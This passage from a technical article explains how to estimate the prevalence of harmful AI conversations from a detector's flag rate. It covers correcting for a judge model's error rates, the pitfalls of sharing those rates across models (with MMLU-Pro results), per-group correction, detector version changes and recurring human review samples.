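An AI company that validates its detector on one assistant's conversations may want to reuse the result for the next assistant. Fiedler tested a similar shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The biology comparison mentioned earlier was part of this test. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a larger model judged whether their reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers to a third of the questions and applied them to both models. This halves the number of human labels a comparison needs.

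The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last column gives the difference in the judge's $J$ between Gemma's answers and Qwen's.

| Subject and judge | True | Raw | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | Difference in $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49 to −19) | −0.2 (−64 to +53) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
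| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34 to −12) | −6.6 (−64 to +35) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |
| Math, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−16 to −3) | −3.7 (−18 to +8) | −0.12 (−0.25 to +0.02) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12 to +32) | −7.3 (−29 to +12) | −0.10 (−0.25 to +0.04) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so the raw comparison favored the wrong model. The shared correction divided the raw difference by the judge's $J$ on Qwen's answers, which was 0.38, and so increased Gemma's deficit from 12.7 points to 33. In all four rows, the correction moved the estimate further from the truth. Using separate error rates for each model avoided confidently favoring the wrong one, but the intervals were too wide to be useful.

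Fiedler argues that this magnification affects any method that shares error rates between models. A true difference of $\Delta\theta$ changes the flag rate by only $J\Delta\theta$. Recovering $\Delta\theta$ therefore requires dividing by $J$, which also enlarges any mismatch between the models' error rates by a factor of $1/J$.

Fiedler's simulations, with a true difference of 5 points, separately varied the level of $J$ and the difference in $J$ between the models. When the difference in $J$ was fixed at 0.05, the shared correction's intervals missed the true value too often even at moderate $J$, and more often as $J$ fell. When the first model's $J$ was fixed at 0.3, the error grew with the difference in $J$. Once that difference reached 0.3, the shared correction had a larger bias and worse coverage than the raw comparison. PPI++ with separate labels for each model kept its coverage near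 95% throughout.

Magnification matters less for the harm detectors considered here, because dividing by 0.89 enlarges a mismatch by only 12%. But even a tiny mismatch in $f$ is a problem for them, because it is large relative to the prevalence.

Fiedler recommends checking the difference in $J$ before sharing error rates, and treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them. The math and engineering rows both pass this check and still give confidently wrong results. In engineering, the judge accepted 36% of Gemma's wrong answers and 20% of Qwen's, but it also accepted slightly more of Gemma's correct answers, which offset part of the difference in $J$. For rare harm, the check would be useless, since a rise in $f$ from 1.00% to 1.05% lowers $J$ only from 0.8900 to 0.8895. A team should compare $f$ directly, which requires human labels on both models'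 outputs and, as Fiedler notes, reduces the expected saving.

### Separate rates for separate groups

If $f$ differs between groups that the team can identify automatically, such as languages or topics, Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group with its own error rates and then weighting the results by the groups' current shares $W_g$:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_g W_g\,\frac{\hat p_g - \hat f_g}{\hat r_g - \hat f_g}.$$

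In the example with false-positive rates of 0.3% and 2.3%, the estimate would stay at 0.1% when the second group's share grew from 35% to 37.5%, because the weights would change with that share.

This needn't take more labels. If the team divides the negatives between groups in proportion to $W_g\sqrt{f_g(1-f_g)}/J_g$, it needs about 990,000 negatives for an overall relative standard error of 10%, compared with 1.25 million for a single rate. Measuring each group's rate precisely takes far more. If the harm's prevalence is 0.1% in both groups, a 10% error in each requires about 370,000 negatives for the first and 2.9 million for the second.

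Grouping doesn't help when $f$ changes inside a group, or when a product launch brings in users unlike any in the validation set. For example, a team that groups by language would miss a shift in topics within English.

### When the detector changes

A new version of the detector needs a new $f$, but not necessarily new human labels. Fiedler points out that a team can run a new judge on the items that people have already labeled. It can also run the old and new versions on the same current traffic and compare their flag rates. The harm is identical in both runs, so

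$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = (1-\theta)\,\Delta f + \theta\,\Delta r.$$

For a rare harm, the last term is tiny, so the difference in flag rates is almost exactly the change in $f$. If recall changed by 5 points and the team ignored it, the new $\hat f$ would be off by 0.005 points and the prevalence estimate by about 6%. The team can make this comparison only if it still has access to the old version, which is a good reason to fix the model version where the provider allows it, as Pinterest does.

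Neither method can detect a change in traffic. The stored conversations stay the same, and comparing two detectors on today's traffic doesn't show how today's harmless conversations differ from last year's.

### A recurring sample

To notice changes in traffic, reviewers have to read some current conversations. Suppose the team knows the original $f$ exactly and tests for a change at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change, it must be about 2.8 standard errors in size (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). With $k$ new labels, the smallest detectable change is

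$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{k}} \quad\text{for random negatives, and}\quad 2.8\,p\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{k}} \quad\text{for flagged items,}$$

if traffic is plentiful and $\theta$ is small. The table applies this to the 1% detector. The figures for 300 and 1,000 negatives are rough, because reviewers would expect only 3 and 10 false positives.

| Labels per check | Change in $f$, random negatives | Error in prevalence | Change in $f$, flagged items | Error in prevalence |
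|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 points | 1,800% | 0.048 points | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.88 points | 990% | 0.027 points | 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 points | 310% | 0.008 points | 9% |

With 1,000 random negatives, the false-positive rate would have to roughly double before the team could expect to notice. Detecting a rise from 1.00% to 1.05% would take about 310,000 random negatives but only 280 flagged conversations.

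The flagged sample distinguishes between the two possible causes of a higher flag rate, more false alarms and more harm. If the flag rate rises from 1.089% to 1.139%, reviewers should find about 22 harmful conversations among 280 flagged ones if false alarms caused the rise, and about 35 if more harm did.

When an alert fires, Pinterest reruns its labeler on the same items and sends specialists the positives that most influence the estimate. If the specialists confirm a labeling error, the team estimates $f$ and $r$ again and recalculates the estimates for the affected days.

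If recall is known, reviewed flags also measure current prevalence directly. A sample of 280 flags gives a relative standard error of about 20%, which falls to 10% when four weekly samples are combined. A team that reviews 280 flags a week can therefore publish a monthly prevalence without using a stored $f$. It would need the stored value only for daily figures, and could update it from the same flags.
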